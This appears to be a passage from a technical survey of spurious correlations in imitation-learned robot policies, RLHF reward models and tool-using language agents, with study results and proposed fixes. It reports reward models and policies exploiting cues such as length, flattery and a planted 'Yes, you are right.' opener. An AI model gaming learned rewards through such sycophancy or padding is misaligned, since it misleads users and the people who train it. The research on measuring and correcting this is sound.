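*CUPID* (2025) and Agia's doctoral thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), report the same real-robot test, in which the spurious cue is the background colour rather than something the expert's actions produced. The robot has to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out vertically if another book is stacked on top and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but each motion usually appeared with its own background colour. In front of the white background that went with horizontal pulls, the trained policy often pulled horizontally even when a book was on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 trials.

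The repair, also called CUPID, removes harmful demonstrations. It runs the policy 25 times and scores each demonstration by its effect on success, using influence functions, which estimate how a trained network would change without a given training example. Removing the worst half of the demonstrations raised success to 84%. A gain that large in 25 trials is unlikely to be due to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

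Most of the harmful demonstrations were horizontal pulls in front of white. Suppose 45 pulls in front of white were horizontal and 5 were vertical. Deleting 40 of the horizontal ones would leave 5 of each, and white would no longer predict the motion. Deletion can balance the data this way only if they already include some vertical pulls in front of white.

Two competing methods identified the wrong problem. One trained a classifier to distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and Agia reports that it seemed to attribute failures to the stacked book instead of the background. The other favoured demonstrations with consistent motion, so it kept the horizontal pulls. CUPID avoided both mistakes without identifying the background as a variable. But all the trials used the white background, so they do not show whether the new policy ignores background colour or how well it would perform in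 front of the other background.

### Reward models that favour the wrong features

Rewards learned from people's preferences can depend on spurious cues, just as policies that copy people's actions can. Kaddour and colleagues describe a study of three robot tasks in which learned rewards depended on non-causal features even after training on many preference comparisons.

Developers of language models use such comparisons on a large scale, in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual model of the choice is

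P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. If longer answers won more often in the comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, in which case the language model will learn to pad its answers.

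Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, so that side effects of rewriting wouldn't count as effects of the feature. Three people judged each pair.

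Across four reward models, the model's choice differed from that of most human judges on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Both the models and people strongly favoured lists, so they disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested them. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

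The reward models' preferences partly reflect the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. The equivalent rate for jargon was 54.4%, a slight preference compared with the reward models' strong one.

### Training on edited answers

To weaken these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original label. Further training on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

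The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, so the new data contain the opposite correlation rather than no correlation.

This method also requires a list of suspect features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method intended to avoid that requirement. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model learns from these pairs to favor those qualities. For a second set of pairs, Crome attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new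 question, so the reward model learns to ignore the remaining differences, including those in length and format that nobody listed.

With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method, and 81.2% for ordinary training. Its largest gains were on safety and reasoning. On reWordBench, which rewords the test items without changing their meaning, it beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, and RRM's fell by 21.5%, so most of Crome's lead on reworded items comes from higher general accuracy and only a little from greater robustness.

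Crome's theoretical guarantee assumes perfect edits and spurious features that do not depend on the causal ones. Srivastava and colleagues themselves note that an edit for clarity can also change an answer's length, which violates the second assumption.

### Penalising dependence on a cue

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a penalty instead of edited answers. Ideally, the reward would stay the same if only the spurious feature Z changed. Since it is hard to produce a version of an answer that differs only in, say, length, they require something weaker, which is that the scores be statistically independent of Z. They sort answers into bins by Z and minimise

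preference loss + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ(r), Pₘ′(r)), summed over pairs of bins m and m′.

Pₘ(r) is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much two distributions differ.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is necessary but not sufficient for the ideal. For example, a reward model could give higher scores to long answers on maths questions and to short answers on history questions. With equal numbers of maths and history questions, long and short answers would have the same distribution of scores, so the penalty would be zero even though every score depended on length.

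A perfect reward model can also incur the penalty. If 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, a model that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one averages 0.8 for long answers and 0.4 for short ones, and it is penalized for the difference. The classifier in MISA had the same weakness. A second version of the penalty compares scores separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones, which avoids the problem here if people always prefer correct answers.

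In the main test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. The researchers then trained language models on the learned rewards and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the second version reduced it to 19.8%.

On film reviews that mentioned a concept associated with positive labels in training, however, the second version lowered average accuracy in judging sentiment from 73.9% to 57.6%, whereas the basic penalty raised it to 88.0%. Both versions need someone to specify Z.

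### Splitting the representation

Two methods from 2026 don't require anyone to name the spurious cue in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which divides a reward model's internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. The model computes the reward from the causal part alone. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. Another term in the training objective limits how much information the causal part can hold.

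In a similar test with a planted opening phrase, CausalRM's accuracy on dialogue fell by 1.7 points, to 70.6%, while an ordinary reward model's fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%. After reinforcement learning with CausalRM, average accuracy on two sets of maths problems was 74.0%, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for the best alternative.

CausalRM's training objective does not explain this robustness well. The objective sorts information by whether it predicts preferences, and the planted phrase does predict them. The preference loss therefore favours putting the phrase in the causal part, and the second network pushes it out of the non-causal part. Only the limit on information works against putting the phrase in the causal part. CausalRM does not compare environments, so its objective does not distinguish a cause of people's preferences from a reliable correlate.

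Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that a good answer reveals what the question was. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and use its error to adjust the reward model's training. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder can detect some irrelevant style but not quality. It ranked an original answer above a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at distinguishing the answers people preferred from those they rejected.

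The theory behind this method assumes that spurious features are independent of the prompt. Length violates this assumption whenever a user asks for an essay or a one-line reply. Safe refusals are also a problem, because a refusal can look off-topic next to a harmful answer that does what the user asked. Lu and colleagues handle this by switching the adjustment off when the preferred answer's error is much larger than the other answer's.

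### An agent that searches when it sees a label

Spurious cues can also affect an agent's intermediate decisions, and a reward for correct answers may not reveal this effect. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

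In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. The cue was a label naming a web index, a tag with the word "reference", or an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. None of these says anything about whether a search is needed. The researchers then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the cue and compared the search rates:

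Δ = search rate with the cue − search rate without it.

The table gives search rates in per cent on two sets of maths problems, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K. The last column is for agents trained with an additional penalty.

| Cue | Test problems | Without cue | With cue | With cue, after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.0 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9 | 40.1 | 0.2 |
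| Answer-format instruction | DeepMath | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 |
| Answer-format instruction | GSM8K | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 1.8 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 1.2 | 21.3 | 0.1 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Adding a cue at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points for agents trained without any cue. The habit may not show in final answers. With the web-index label, the agent searched in 40% of GSM8K cases with the cue and almost never without it, but its accuracy was similar, at 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it.

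The reverse experiment produced no clear effect. The researchers added cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems in training. These cues raised the use of Python on factual questions by at most 5.2 points, about the same as in agents that had never seen a cue in training. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

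They then swapped the cues to check whether the wording was responsible. Programming cues on factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on maths problems had almost no effect on the use of Python. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only when the agent had learned to use the tool well and the cue's wording suited the tool. The evidence that skill matters is limited, because the experiment compares only two tasks, which differ in many ways besides how well the agent learned them. Each condition also had only one run of 30 training steps, on a model much smaller than the leading agents of 2026.

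Adding counterexamples to the training data helped only once there were enough of them. When 80% of the questions with the answer-format cue were factual, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70%, the effect disappeared. In the kitchen example, a mixture of plates would have made the wallpaper policy lose reward, but here an unneeded search doesn't reduce the reward as long as the final answer is right.

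The repair penalises such searches. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent loses 0.5 for each call judged unnecessary. A correct answer with one unneeded search then earns 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty nearly eliminated the cue's effect without lowering accuracy on the maths problems. The published results for the penalty cover only maths problems, so they do not show whether the agent still searches when it should.

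The penalty works without identifying causal variables because it applies to every unnecessary tool call, whatever prompted it. It does depend on the judge's decisions about which calls are necessary. The judge is told to count a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, so using a tool to double-check an answer counts as unnecessary. An agent trained this way could stop checking its answers as well as stop making calls prompted by spurious cues, and any systematic error by the judge becomes part of the reward.

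### Which causal assumptions carry over

An experimenter can intervene on a model's input by using two prompts that differ only in a cue. Because the experimenter controls the whole input, comparing the model's responses measures the cue's effect directly, without a causal graph, environments that happen to vary, or assumptions about hidden causes. Editing an answer's length or tone isolates that feature less well, because the edit can also change the content. Rewriting the answer twice removes only some of these side effects.

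Choosing the target is harder for a reward model than it was for the robot. Invariant causal prediction looks for the causes of a given target, which here is a person's choice. If people choose an answer partly because it is long or contains a list, those features are causes of the choice, and a correct causal method would keep them. Wang and colleagues include an arrow from such features to the choice in their causal graph and treat it as a bias to remove. Someone has to judge before training whether a preference for lists is a bias or a reasonable taste, because this can't be determined from the data.

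The paired tests also cover only the cues that someone thought to edit. In the tool study, the researchers knew which label to remove because they had planted it. Testing the same agent for length, lists and flattery could have missed the web-index label. Crome needs no list of spurious cues, but it needs a language model to list the qualities that matter. If that list omits something people care about, the reward model could learn to undervalue it.
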